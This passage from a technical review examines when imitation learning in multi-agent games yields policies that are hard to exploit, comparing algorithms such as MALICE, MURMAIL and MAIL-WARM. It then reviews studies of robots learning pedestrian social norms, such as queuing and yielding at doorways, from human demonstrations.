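The proof uses a reward under which every agent loses 1 point whenever a particular combination of actions occurs in a particular state, and nothing else affects the reward. Any one agent can avoid the penalty by not playing its part in the combination, so a planner's regret is the expected number of times the combination occurs in that state. If it occurs in 20% of the steps of a ten-step task, the regret is 2. Two planners with the same regret must recommend the combination equally often in that state. Repeating the argument for every state and every combination shows that the two planners have the same occupancy measure,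 so their values are equal under any reward.

If the regret gap is zero only under the true reward, the value gap can still be positive. Suppose that at the narrow gap the expert always sends A first and the learner always sends B first. Both arrangements are equilibria, so both planners have zero regret and the regret gap is zero. But A's payoff falls from 3 to 2, so the value gap is 1. Tang and colleagues use a game in which both agents get 2 points if they both choose the second action, 1 point if they both choose the first, and nothing if they choose differently. If the expert has both agents choose the second action and the learner has both choose the first, each agent gets 1 point less under the learner, although neither could gain by deviating alone.

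The same payoffs show why inferring a reward does not solve the problem. Suppose that the experts in this game always choose the first action. An inverse method could infer that agreeing on either action is worth 1 point, since this fits the recordings as well as the true payoffs do. Under the inferred payoffs, it is an equilibrium for each agent to choose by tossing a coin. Under the true payoffs, the coin-tossers average 0.75 points each, and either could raise its own average to 1 by always choosing the second action. Here the learner has a value gap of 0.25 as well as a regret of 0.25.

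### What an exact match guarantees, and what a near match does not

Bergerault and colleagues, writing in February 2026, asked when matching the expert's occupancy measure is enough to learn a Nash equilibrium. They found that an exact match is enough if the expert visits every state. In any state that comes up at all, the frequencies of the actions determine the policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho_\pi(s,a')}$$

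If play reaches every state, the learner has the expert's whole policy, including the response to any deviation. But the formula divides zero by zero in any state that play never reaches, so it doesn't determine what the expert would do there.

Some imitation methods match only the states, not the actions. This is convenient when the data are videos, which show where people went but not always what they did to get there. Bergerault and colleagues show that matching states is not enough, even if the expert visits all of them. In their game, two players share a reward and move among three states, starting in each with equal probability. The two experts always choose the same action, spend a third of their time in each state, and earn 2/3 of a point per step on average. In the learned policies, player 2 always chooses the other action. The players still spend a third of their time in each state,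 but they lose 1 point at every step.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the experts' value is about 6.7 and the learners' is −10. Player 2 could gain this difference by switching to the expert's action, so the Nash gap is at least 16.7, out of a possible 20. The value gap is just as large, so this failure would occur even if every agent followed the learned policy. The example therefore supports recording actions, but it doesn't show a problem specific to strategic agents.

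In practice, a learner never copies the expert exactly, which causes further trouble even when the expert visits every state. In another game from the same paper, player 1 takes a long detour to delay reaching a state where he loses a point per step because of player 2's behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a detour of 73 states, that state makes up less than 0.5% of the experts' discounted behaviour. A learner can therefore get player 2's policy there completely wrong and still have a cloning error of at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 2. If the learned player 2 rewards player 1 in that state, player 1 no longer has a reason to take the detour, and his best policy becomes the opposite of the expert's in every state.

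A designer has no known efficient way, in general, to calculate how exploitable a copy could be from its matching error. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing even the best case, the smallest Nash gap that policies with a given matching error could have, is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. The result holds even for games with a single payoff table, and even if the designer knows all the payoffs.

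Tang and colleagues' game already rules out a general worst-case guarantee that shrinks to zero with the matching error. These results leave room for looser bounds, and they don't apply if the designer can assume more about the game or question the expert during training. A small game may also be easy to check by hand. But a designer who has only recordings and knows nothing else about the game cannot use a low imitation error as evidence that the policy is hard to exploit.

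### When the value gap is the right measure

The regret gap matters only if an agent might deviate. Tang and colleagues accept that in many real settings agents are not strategic, and that the value gap is then a reasonable objective. The value gap is also much easier to keep small, because single-agent methods and their guarantees carry over to the agents' joint policy.

A team of robots with one owner is the clearest case in which no agent has aims of its own that could lead it to depart from the learned policy. Examples include Kraus and Kuckling's swarm and robots that share a warehouse or carry a plank together. The policy still needs to cope with unfamiliar states, because robots can break down or meet an obstacle, but no robot will seek out those states for its own benefit.

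People can also be predictable enough for the value gap to be an appropriate measure. Pilots normally follow air traffic control, and most drivers stop at red lights even when they are in a hurry. They risk losing their licences, being fined or crashing, and those risks remain when a new program takes over the signals. A pedestrian who passes a delivery robot only once also has little chance to learn its weaknesses.

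Regret is also a demanding standard because it assumes that an agent finds its best deviation. In the ten-step game, agent 1 has to disobey twice in a row to gain the eight points. Disobeying only in $s_0$ gains nothing, so an agent that experiments casually might well give up too early. Drivers in real traffic probably search for deviations less thoroughly than this standard requires.

This defence is weakest where people encounter the same policy repeatedly. A commuter who uses a routing app every day can compare its suggestions with other roads, and a driver who finds a good short cut can tell others. Local drivers who share the road with a fleet of identical cars have many chances to learn whether those cars always give way. Opponents in a competitive game, or bidders in repeated auctions, deliberately look for such weaknesses.

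## What lets a learner reach an equilibrium from demonstrations

A routing app that the same commuters use every day has to respond to deviations about as well as the expert would. The learner can find out how the expert would respond from recordings that happen to include the states deviations lead to, or by asking the expert. Otherwise, the designer has to assume something about the game that makes the expert's behaviour predictable in unrecorded states.

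### Recordings that cover the deviations

Tang and colleagues first assume that the expert spends at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time in every state. If a clone's average error in the expert's states is $\varepsilon$, its regret gap is then at most on the order of

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, u H}{\beta}$$

where $H$ is the horizon and $u$ limits how much a single step can change an agent's total. In the worst case, neither cloning nor inverse reinforcement learning can avoid the factor $1/\beta$, and it can be enormous. Suppose that a state records a driver's whole route so far, and that drivers turn left or right equally often at each of 20 junctions. Each complete route then comes up about once in a million trips.

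A rare state does no harm if no deviator would go there. In May 2025, Freihaut and colleagues therefore compared how often a deviator visits each state with how often the recordings do. The concentrability coefficient is the largest of these ratios:

$$C = \max_{s}\frac{d_{\text{deviator}}(s)}{d_{\text{data}}(s)}$$

The deviator here plays a best response to the learned policy, while everyone else plays as the experts would. Because the learned policy is unknown in advance, $C_{\max}$ is the largest ratio over all the policies the learner might learn.

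Suppose one state makes up 1% of the data but 50% of a deviator's time, and no other state has a higher ratio. The coefficient is then 50. An error in that state counts 50 times as much under the deviator's state visits as in the average cloning error, so the average has to be 50 times smaller. Making a statistical error 50 times smaller takes about 50² = 2,500 times as much data. This is why the known upper bound for cloning grows with $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the target for the Nash gap.

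In October 2025, Freihaut and colleagues proved a lower bound of order $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ on the data needed by any method that has only recordings. In the example, poor coverage multiplies this bound by 50 and the upper bound by 2,500, and the amount of data actually needed could be anywhere between the two bounds. Both bounds grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so no method that uses only recordings can improve on how fast cloning's data needs grow as the target gets stricter. If a deviator can reach a state that the data never include, the coefficient $C_{\max}$ is infinite and no amount of data is enough.

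### Why even irrational deviations matter

The May 2025 results left open which deviations the recordings have to cover. The three-state game from the previous section shows that it is unsafe to ignore deviations that would lose against the real expert, even though a sensible opponent would not try them against the expert.

Player 2 decides where play goes from the first state. In the second state, neither player wins or loses anything. In the third, they play a version of Matching Pennies, and player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins:

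| Player 1's payoff | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | $1 + \Delta$ | −1 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | −1 | 1 |

The extra $\Delta$ gives player 1 a small advantage. If $\Delta$ is 0.4, an expert player 1 shows heads about 45% of the time and wins 0.09 points a round on average, whatever player 2 does. An expert player 2 therefore never enters the third state, and the recordings contain no examples of how to play there.

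Suppose the cloned player 1 always shows heads in that state. Player 2 can then enter it, show tails and win a point every round. Freihaut and colleagues call such a deviation irrational because it would lose against the expert, but it is sensible against the clone.

With these payoffs, a clone that tosses a fair coin in the third state would be safe, because player 2 could gain nothing by entering. But the learner doesn't know the payoffs. Suppose instead that one of player 1's actions wins 0.1 points and the other loses 1 point, whatever player 2 does. An expert would choose the winning action, so player 2 would again stay away. A clone that doesn't know which action is which would lose an average of 0.45 points a round by tossing a coin, and any other rule would do at least as badly in one of the two possible cases.

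Designers usually can't check whether their recordings cover enough. Freihaut and colleagues calculated $C_{\max}$ for the three-state game but found this challenging even for two players on a nine-square grid.

### Giving the important recordings more weight

Tang and colleagues' algorithm MALICE still needs recordings that cover every state, but it pays more attention to the ones that a deviator would visit. It doesn't ask the expert anything:

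1. Start with any policy.
2. For each agent and each possible deviation, simulate what happens if that agent deviates while the others follow the current policy.
3. Weight each recorded state by how often the deviator visits it, divided by how often the expert does.
4. Calculate the weighted cloning error for each deviation and take the largest.
5. Update the policy to reduce the errors found so far, and repeat.

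An error in the state from the earlier example would count 50 times. Tang and colleagues show that the regret gap is then at most on the order of $\varepsilon u H$, without the factor $1/\beta$.

However, $\varepsilon$ now stands for the weighted error, which is harder to reduce. Only about ten of 1,000 recorded states would be the state that counts 50 times. The weights make the learner concentrate on those ten examples but don't add more, so the lower bound on data still applies to MALICE.

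It also has to go through every deviation. A deviation assigns an action to each combination of state and recommendation, so an agent with three actions and ten states has $3^{30}$ of them, or about 200 trillion.

### Asking the expert about deviations

BLADES, the other algorithm from Tang and colleagues, drops the coverage assumption but requires an expert it can query. It simulates each deviation, asks the expert what to do in the resulting states, and trains on the answers. This extends DAgger from the learner's own mistakes to other agents' deviations.

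In the ten-step game from the previous section, BLADES would try the deviation in which agent 1 disobeys twice. This would lead to the unrecorded state, where the expert would recommend the action that makes disobeying pointless. The bound on the regret gap is again of order $\varepsilon u H$. But BLADES goes through the same trillions of deviations as MALICE, and Tang and colleagues leave practical versions of both to future work.

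A program can avoid this list by training an opponent to look for weaknesses. Freihaut and colleagues first describe a version called MAIL-BRO, which relies on an oracle that returns the best response to any policy. This is a lot to ask for, because the best response depends on the payoffs that the designer couldn't write down. Their second algorithm, MURMAIL, has an opponent that looks for disagreement with the expert instead:

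1. Start with any policies for the two players.
2. Hold player 1's current policy fixed and train an opponent whose only reward is for reaching states where that policy differs from the expert's.
3. Play the two against each other, pick a state that comes up, and ask the expert for player 1's action there.
4. Move player 1's policy slightly towards the answer.
5. Do the same for player 2, and repeat the whole process many times.

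The expert gives actions without their probabilities, so in step 2 the program queries the expert twice independently in each state and estimates the disagreement from the two answers. The method works because an opponent can gain from the learner's errors only by reaching states where the learner departs from the expert. An opponent that seeks out such states will find at least as much disagreement as one trying to win.

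MURMAIL is expensive because it trains two new opponents in every round and needs the expert's answers throughout. MAIL-WARM, from October 2025, does the exploring first:

1. Let the expert play as player 2.
2. For each state and each time step, train player 1 to reach that state at that time. It gets a reward of 1 for succeeding and nothing otherwise.
3. Keep all the policies from this training. Play many games between the expert and policies drawn from the collection at random, and record the expert's actions.
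4. Swap the roles and repeat.
5. Clone both players from the new recordings.

The last step is ordinary behaviour cloning, but the data now include the expert's responses to an opponent who has visited almost every state. With $S$ states, $A$ actions per player and a horizon of $H$, a deviating player can visit a state at most $2SAH$ times as often as that state appears in the data, except for states so hard to reach that errors there matter little. This limit doesn't depend on which states the experts would have visited on their own.

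The table shows how the amount of expert data behind each guarantee grows as the target Nash gap $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

| Method | What it needs | Growth of expert data | Increase when the target is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Recordings that cover the deviations | $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |
| MAIL-BRO | Queryable expert and best-response oracle | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 times |
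| MURMAIL | Queryable expert | $1/\varepsilon^8$ | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | Queryable expert | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |

MURMAIL's guarantee requires 100 million times as many queries when the target $\varepsilon$ is ten times smaller, while MAIL-WARM's requires 100 times as many. Freihaut and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on $1/\varepsilon^2$ scaling, even if it can query the expert.

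An algorithm with a good rate can still need a very large amount of expert data. MAIL-WARM's bound includes the factors $S^3$, $A^3$ and $H^7$. For a game with 72 states and four actions, the product of the first two is already about 24 million. The bound is worst-case, so the real requirement may be far lower, but the bound is not a useful basis for planning a study with human experts.

Freihaut and colleagues tested the methods on a game of that size, in which two players race to the corner of a three-by-three grid. More recordings did not bring the clones closer to an equilibrium. More queries reduced the Nash gap for both MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer of them. But in the May 2025 experiments, cloning could learn from less data than MURMAIL when the recordings covered the deviations well.

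The researchers also tried recordings from a mixture of several equilibria, which cover more states. This lowered the clones' Nash gap but didn't remove it. The approach suits zero-sum games, where any mixture of equilibrium strategies is itself an equilibrium strategy. It would not work at the narrow gap, where the two customs clash.

### Generalising to states nobody recorded

MAIL-WARM learns to reach each state separately, which is impractical in a game with millions of states. A learner may not have to treat every state as new. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, study linear Markov games, where the designer supplies a list of features for each state and action. When the other players play as experts, one player's rewards and chances of reaching each next state are weighted sums of those features.

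They replace the comparison of states with a comparison of features:

$$C_\varphi = \max\sqrt{\bar\varphi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\bar\varphi}$$

Here $\bar\varphi$ is the average of the features a deviator encounters, and the matrix $\Lambda$ summarises how strongly the recordings represent each combination of features. The maximum is over deviations and time steps.

Suppose that half the recorded states have the features (1, 0), for light traffic, and half have (0, 1), for heavy traffic. A deviator brings about medium traffic, (0.5, 0.5), which no recording contains. The state-by-state coefficient is infinite, but $\Lambda$ has 0.5 for each feature and the new coefficient is

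$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{0.5} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.5}} = 1$$

The expert's behaviour in light and heavy traffic is then enough to work out what to do in medium traffic, as long as the features determine how the game works and what the expert does. Giving every state the same features would produce a coefficient of 1 in any game, but those features would describe almost no game correctly. The features therefore have to be detailed enough to describe the game and the expert's policy, but not so detailed that every state looks unique.

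This balance was hard to find even on the three-by-three grid. Viano and colleagues tried cloning with three sets of features: one that treated every state as unique, one based on relations between similar states, and one from a neural network. The first two fitted the recordings perfectly, but the clones remained exploitable. With the neural network's features, the Nash gap fell to zero. The relational features look like a sensible choice, and their perfect fit to the recordings did not reveal that the clones would be exploitable.

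If good features are hard to find, the designer can combine imperfect ones with queries to the expert. In Viano and colleagues' interactive algorithm, the expert plays one side, and the other side is rewarded only for reaching situations whose features have rarely come up. The algorithm then clones the expert's responses. The number of queries in its guarantee depends on the number of features, not the number of states, but doubling the features multiplies it by 16. On the grid, the algorithm succeeded with both sets of features for which cloning had failed.

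Viano and colleagues also built a neural-network version, which has no formal guarantee. In Tic-Tac-Toe, it closed the Nash gap, while behavioral cloning did not. In Connect4, where the first player can always force a win, the expert was a perfect solver. The table shows how often the learned policy won as first player.

| Opponent | Cloning with queries | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to exploit the learned policy | 21% | 0% |
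| Solver, noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

Queries helped against every opponent. But the policy won only 21% of games against an opponent trained to beat it, while the expert would have won them all. That opponent's training was also approximate, so the policy might win less often against a stronger one.

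### Experts with a dominant strategy

In some games, every agent has a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. The designer then needs neither coverage nor queries, because no agent gains by responding to the others. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, nobody can do better than bidding what the item is worth to them.

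If every expert has such a strategy, Bergerault and colleagues prove that cloning with an error of $\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}$ gives

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi) \le \frac{2n\,\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for $n$ agents. When an agent's best response to the clones is simply the expert's own strategy, it no longer matters what unusual opportunities the clones might offer in unseen states. The Nash gap is then a comparison between following the expert and following an imperfect copy, much like the value gap.

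With two agents, a discount factor of 0.9 and a cloning error of 0.01, the Nash gap is at most 4 points out of a possible 20. To guarantee a gap of at most 1 point, the designer would have to reduce the error to 0.0025. If the agents are more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, the same error of 0.01 gives a bound of 400, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 200. A useful guarantee for such patient agents requires extremely accurate cloning.

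Dominant strategies are also rare in the tasks that motivate learning from demonstrations. Neither driver at the narrow gap has one, and neither do the agents in any other task that depends on a convention.

Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to games where small errors don't change anyone's best response by much. Let $\delta(\varepsilon)$ be the most that a cloning error of $\varepsilon$ in the other agents can shift an agent's best response, on a scale from 0 to 2. Then

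$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi) \le \frac{2n\,\varepsilon_{\text{BC}} + \delta(\varepsilon_{\text{BC}})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Suppose the experts at the narrow gap always have A go and B wait. A's best response stays the same as long as the cloned B goes less than one time in five, which corresponds to an error of 0.4. B's best response stays the same under even larger errors in A. So $\delta$ is zero for any error below 0.4, and the drivers get the same guarantee as if they had dominant strategies.

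The equilibrium in which both drivers randomise is much more fragile. Each driver goes one time in five, and if B goes slightly less often, A's best response jumps to always going. This is a shift of 1.6 on the same scale, so the bound stays large no matter how accurate the clones are.

We had to know the payoffs to work this out. A designer who learns from demonstrations usually doesn't know them, and would have to use some other knowledge of the game to argue that best responses are stable. Bergerault and colleagues suggest that best responses will be more stable if agents get a small reward for varying their actions, which smooths out sudden switches.

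### Do these assumptions hold?

All of these guarantees compare the learner with an expert who is hard to exploit. The regret gap is still useful if the expert falls a little short, because Tang and colleagues show that the learner's regret is at most the expert's regret plus the gap. If drivers could save at most three minutes by disobeying the old app and the regret gap is one minute, they can save at most four by disobeying the new one. The results for MURMAIL, MAIL-WARM and linear games assume that the experts play an exact Nash equilibrium. Ordinary drivers have not worked one out, and a learner that faithfully copies a driver who is easy to exploit will be just as easy to exploit.

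The experiments with these methods are also much simpler than traffic. They use two-player zero-sum games, where players never have to choose a convention, although the theory extends to more players and to partly shared interests. The experts were programs that had already solved the game.

Queries suit some practical tasks very well. The expert in Tang and colleagues' routing app is an older program, which a designer could query about millions of imaginary traffic jams overnight. Similarly, a company could query a slow but reliable planner to train a faster one.

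A person is a much less convenient expert. In a queue for a motorway exit, drivers wait their turn because others would close the gap on anyone who tried to cut in. A driver who has never seen anyone try may honestly say that he would close the gap, but then brake when it happens. The learner would then copy a threat that he would not carry out. Testing him in a driving simulator would give better evidence than a questionnaire, but MAIL-WARM would need him to play through a huge number of strange situations, including the practice games in which the opponent is still learning how to reach those situations.

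A learner needs even more answers from experts who randomise, because each answer reveals only one action. In the Matching Pennies example, the learner would need nearly 500 answers in the same state to tell an expert who shows heads 45% of the time from one who shows heads half the time.

Human imperfection helps with coverage. Real drivers sometimes cut into the queue, and a long enough recording shows which drivers close the gap, brake or let them in.

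## Whether demonstrations capture social norms in crowds

Pedestrians follow many norms that nobody has written down for robots. They stand behind the last person in a queue, walk around two people who are talking instead of between them, and make way for someone in a hurry. Konar, Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Learning Goal Conditioned Socially Compliant Navigation From Demonstration Using Risk-Based Features*, write that such rules come naturally to people but "resist simple and explicit definitions". If people's behaviour reflects these norms, a robot should be able to learn them from recordings of people walking.

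### What a hand-written cost contains

Most mobile robots plan a path by minimising a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2024), in *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning*, describe the usual form. The planner divides the floor into small cells and adds up the cost of each move:

$$\text{cost} = \text{distance} + \text{known obstacles} + \text{sensed obstacles}$$

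Many designers also penalize cells near people to protect their personal space, and set a higher penalty in the direction each person is walking.

This works for passing someone in a corridor but not for a queue. If the goal is a ticket counter, the planner's optimal path leads straight to the front of the line. The robot cuts in without hitting anyone and may even keep a polite distance. The same planner will send a robot between two people talking if the gap is wide enough.

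Eirale and colleagues filled both gaps without any demonstrations. They added a fourth term to the cost, which puts invisible walls on the robot's map. For a queue, the wall forms a U around the line, so the only way to the counter starts behind the last person. For a group in conversation, the wall fills the space between them. A small neural network draws the walls from the positions of the people and the goal. The researchers trained it on 500,000 examples generated by a program that places walls at random and then puts people inside them, which is easier than working out the walls from the people.

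The training queues had two to five people. In tests on 400 queues of up to 15 people, the network produced a suitable path for 95.75% of them, and it did slightly better with groups. It also ran on a real robot. So designers can write down the norm of queuing once they have thought of it, and recordings are most valuable for norms that they haven't thought of or can't describe.

### Two collections of recordings

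Researchers have two main ways to record considerate navigation from a robot's point of view. For SCAND, the Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset, people steered robots around the University of Texas at Austin by remote control and tried to be considerate, for example by keeping to the right. *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (Nguyen, Nazeri et al., 2023) presents MuSoHu, a dataset recorded by people who walked through public places in a helmet fitted with a laser scanner, cameras and microphones.

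| | SCAND | MuSoHu |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves | Two kinds of robot, steered by a person | A person |
| Place | A campus in Texas | A campus in Virginia and the Washington DC area |
| Time | 8.7 hours | About 20 hours |
| Distance | About 40 km | About 100 km |
| Recorded trips | 138 | About 300 |
| Demonstrators | 4 | 13 |
| Actions | The operator's commands | Estimated from changes in position |

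(Elsewhere in their paper, Nguyen and colleagues give the number of walkers as seven.)

A helmet is much cheaper to set up than a robot with an operator, but a person's body differs from a robot's. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people have legs while most robots have wheels, that the helmet sits higher than most robots' sensors, and that its view bobs with every step. People also signal where they are going with their eyes, heads and posture. A robot that copies only the path doesn't give those signals, so pedestrians may not understand a movement that would be clear from a person.

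SCAND avoids the mismatch between bodies because its demonstrations come from robots. But Nguyen and colleagues note that it is unclear how differently pedestrians behave around a robot with an operator walking behind it. Pedestrians might trust the robot more, or stop to look.

Neither collection contains many examples of any one norm. Nguyen and colleagues labelled the social situations in MuSoHu and counted 94 cases of passing a group in conversation, 50 of walking across a stationary queue, 45 of going through a narrow doorway, and only five of waiting in line. Crossing a queue that blocks a corridor is polite, but a program would have to learn how it differs from pushing in, and the data contain ten times as many examples of crossing as of waiting.

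A policy cloned from ten MuSoHu trips avoided obstacles on both a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. This shows that some navigation behavior transfers from humans to robots, but a standard planner also avoids obstacles, so the result doesn't show that the policy learned social norms.

### Replacing one pedestrian in a recorded crowd

Konar and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning with features that describe how likely each nearby pedestrian is to collide with the robot. In *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baghi and Dudek (2021) tested that method again alongside a faster one of their own. They used overhead recordings of pedestrians, which show positions but not actions. In each test, they removed one person from the recording and had a simulated agent walk to that person's destination.

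The agents learned from 365 pedestrians on a university campus and were tested on 784 others, from the same campus recordings and a quieter pavement. Agents trained with the new method reached the goal without a collision more often than those trained with the older one, and stayed closer to the paths of the people they replaced. Training took 7.2 hours with the new method and 28.4 with the older one.

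For comparison, they trained a third agent on a hand-written reward:

- 0.1 points for each metre of progress towards the goal
- 1 point for arriving
- −1 for a collision, meaning a distance below 0.2 metres
- a very small penalty between 0.2 and 0.4 metres

This agent never learned to avoid collisions reliably, and it came too close to people far more often than real pedestrians did. But its reward was a weak baseline, because Baghi and Dudek count anything within 1.2 metres as an intrusion on personal space, while the reward has no penalty beyond 0.4 metres. As printed, the small penalty within that range grows as the agent moves away, from 0.002 points at 0.2 metres to 0.004 at 0.4. The learned rewards used features that distinguish people within 0.65 metres and within 1 metre. A designer could have written a penalty at those distances too, so the result is weak evidence that demonstrations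 are necessary.

Both learned agents intruded on personal space less often than the pedestrians they replaced. Baghi and Dudek suggest this is because friends walk close together, while the agents always behaved as if they were alone. If so, the agents learned to keep their distance from strangers but did not learn the custom of walking in a group. That would matter for a robot that accompanies a patient, but hardly for a delivery robot.

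### Who goes first through a doorway

*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to the narrow-gap example. A simulated robot and a simulated person approach a doorway from opposite sides, and only one can pass at a time. The person never backs off. The robot learned from 15 demonstrations by human experts, supplemented with artificial variations on the robot's starting position. Every tenth of a second of a demonstration provided a training example, so the 15 demonstrations yielded many more than 15 training examples.

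From a picture of the room and the paths so far, the program predicts a reward for every spot on the floor. The robot then heads for the better spots. Kathuria and colleagues tested it in 13 new situations at the same doorway, with five runs each:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard collision avoidance | Succeeded only in the 3 situations without a standoff |
| The same, with a written rule for backing off | About 82% |
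| Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | About 82% |
| Their version, which smooths the reward between neighbouring spots | About 92% |

Under the written rule, a robot that has been stuck for ten seconds returns to where it started and waits there. In two of the situations, its starting point was in the person's way. The learned robots waited to one side before a standoff could develop. In situations that required someone to yield, the person took about 20 seconds longer under the written rule than with the learned robots, and the robot took about 30 seconds longer.

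This is good evidence that a few demonstrations can teach a robot where to wait, which the rule's designer got wrong. But a better rule, such as "wait beside the door, out of the person's path", would probably remove most of the failures. The test also left out the difficult part of the norm, deciding who goes first, because the person always had priority. At a real door, that may depend on who is nearer, who is carrying something or who has already stepped back.

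### Several pedestrians with different aims

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024) infer a separate utility function for each pedestrian. One person may give most weight to arriving quickly and another to keeping clear of others. The program adjusts one person's weights at a time, and after each change it solves a game to predict how everyone would walk. The calculation tends to fail when people walk in straight lines at a steady speed, as they mostly do. The researchers avoid this by changing how much randomness the model allows in people's choices, which makes the results somewhat less accurate.

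They recorded pedestrians at a busy campus intersection to create the Speedway dataset. The table shows the average distance in metres between the predicted and real paths. The middle column averages the errors on Speedway and five older sets of pedestrian recordings.

| Method | Speedway | All six sets | SCAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent inverse reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
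| Best of the other methods | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Chandra and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Treating pedestrians as separate decision-makers clearly helped, improving on the single-agent method by 35% on Speedway. The paper's abstract describes this improvement as more than twofold, which better fits the average across the six sets.

Chandra and colleagues built the Speedway scenes from 20 walks left after cleaning the data, five from each of four directions. They made 500 three-person scenes by taking every possible combination of walks from three different directions. Unless all the walkers happened to cross at once, most of these scenes combine people who never met, and someone who doesn't swerve for another walker may have been alone. The results on the other recordings don't have this problem.

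The costs contain only distance to the goal, distance to other people and effort, so no choice of weights could express "join the back of the queue". The method can learn how much room each person likes, which is a useful part of the norm, but the designer still has to supply every other feature.

### If the norm is hard to write, so is the test

Baghi and Dudek raise a problem for the whole field. Researchers use demonstrations because they have no clear measure of good social navigation that they could train a robot to maximise, but without one they also have no direct way to check whether the robot has learned the norm.

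Studies measure compliance with social norms indirectly. One measure is how closely the robot's behavior matches what a person did, but a robot that passes on the other side of a pillar scores poorly even if nobody minds. Another is how often the robot comes too close to someone. Baghi and Dudek's agents did this less often than people, but a robot that never moved would score even better. Measuring whether the robot reaches its goal has the opposite problem, because a robot can get there quickly by pushing into a queue.

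People can recognise rude behaviour without a formula for it, so the problem is less serious than it looks. Knox and colleagues found that researchers who couldn't write a good reward for driving could still tell when a car drove acceptably. The natural test is therefore to put the robot among people, watch how they react and ask them what they thought. Kathuria and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Thomas and Vaughan (2018) had people meet a robot at a doorway and found that an assertive robot could resolve an impasse. That robot followed written rules, so the study shows how to run such a test but not whether a robot that learned from demonstrations would pass it.

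None of the three learning studies above included a test of this kind. Baghi and Dudek used a recorded crowd, so the pedestrians couldn't react. Kathuria and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, and Chandra and colleagues measured predictions. Their results show that programs can learn to move more like pedestrians, but not that pedestrians would accept them.

Partial measures, such as the number of standoffs or how many seconds a robot delays a person coming the other way, are still useful without a full theory of politeness. Like hand-written cost functions, though, they only detect faults that someone has thought of.

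### When the demonstrator wasn't paying attention

Someone who demonstrates a task has to attend to several things at once and may neglect one that matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person guiding a robot arm that carries coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop doesn't matter or the person was busy with the cup.

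They describe this by giving each feature two numbers, a weight $\theta_i$ for how much the person cares about it and an attention level $\beta_i$ for how reliably the demonstrations reflect that:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total amount of feature $i$ along trajectory $\tau$. Each feature has its own attention level, which is an inverse temperature, so we can again infer only the product of the attention level and the weight from behaviour. If a feature's attention level is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about its weight.

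Merker and colleagues' method looks for features that may have been neglected and asks about them:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrators who either attend to the feature or ignore it.
3. Find the set of neglected features that best explains the variation.
4. Tell the person, for example, that the robot is uncertain about distance to the laptop, and ask for more demonstrations.
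5. Infer the reward from all the demonstrations, relying on the new ones for the features the robot asked about and on the old ones for the rest.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations and received up to five more. Asking about the features that the method picked out generally recovered the reward better than asking about random ones, and did nearly as well as a version that was given the features the demonstrator had neglected. The advantage was smaller for some features, such as height above the table, which was often right by accident.

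Twelve people then taught a real robot arm, each giving corrective demonstrations under three conditions. The table shows how the demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward in each condition. A change of 1 would cover the range from the worst test trajectory to the best.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in quality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would currently do the task | −0.016 |
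| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was the only approach that helped on average, but the gain was small and depended on step 5. When the robot weighted all the demonstrations equally, the result for the same condition was −0.017. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The question therefore seems useful mainly because it helps the robot interpret the answer. People who only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had wrong, so the robot could not have assumed that their corrections addressed the right one. Participants didn't find the questions less tiring, and equal numbers preferred watching the robot and being told.

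In the study with people, the robot always named the correct feature, so the study tested the robot's question but not its ability to detect which feature to name. Detection would be harder in a crowd, because how close someone walks to others varies with how busy the street is and whether they are friends, even when the walker is paying full attention.

A feature can also stay constant because the situation never came up. If no recording contains a queue, the number of times the demonstrator pushed in is always zero, and a method that looks for high variation would not flag it for a question. The designer must also have included queues in the list of features. Despite those limits, the method suits people who steer robots or wear helmets for a dataset, since a researcher can ask them for a few more trips.

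### Whose norms the robot learns

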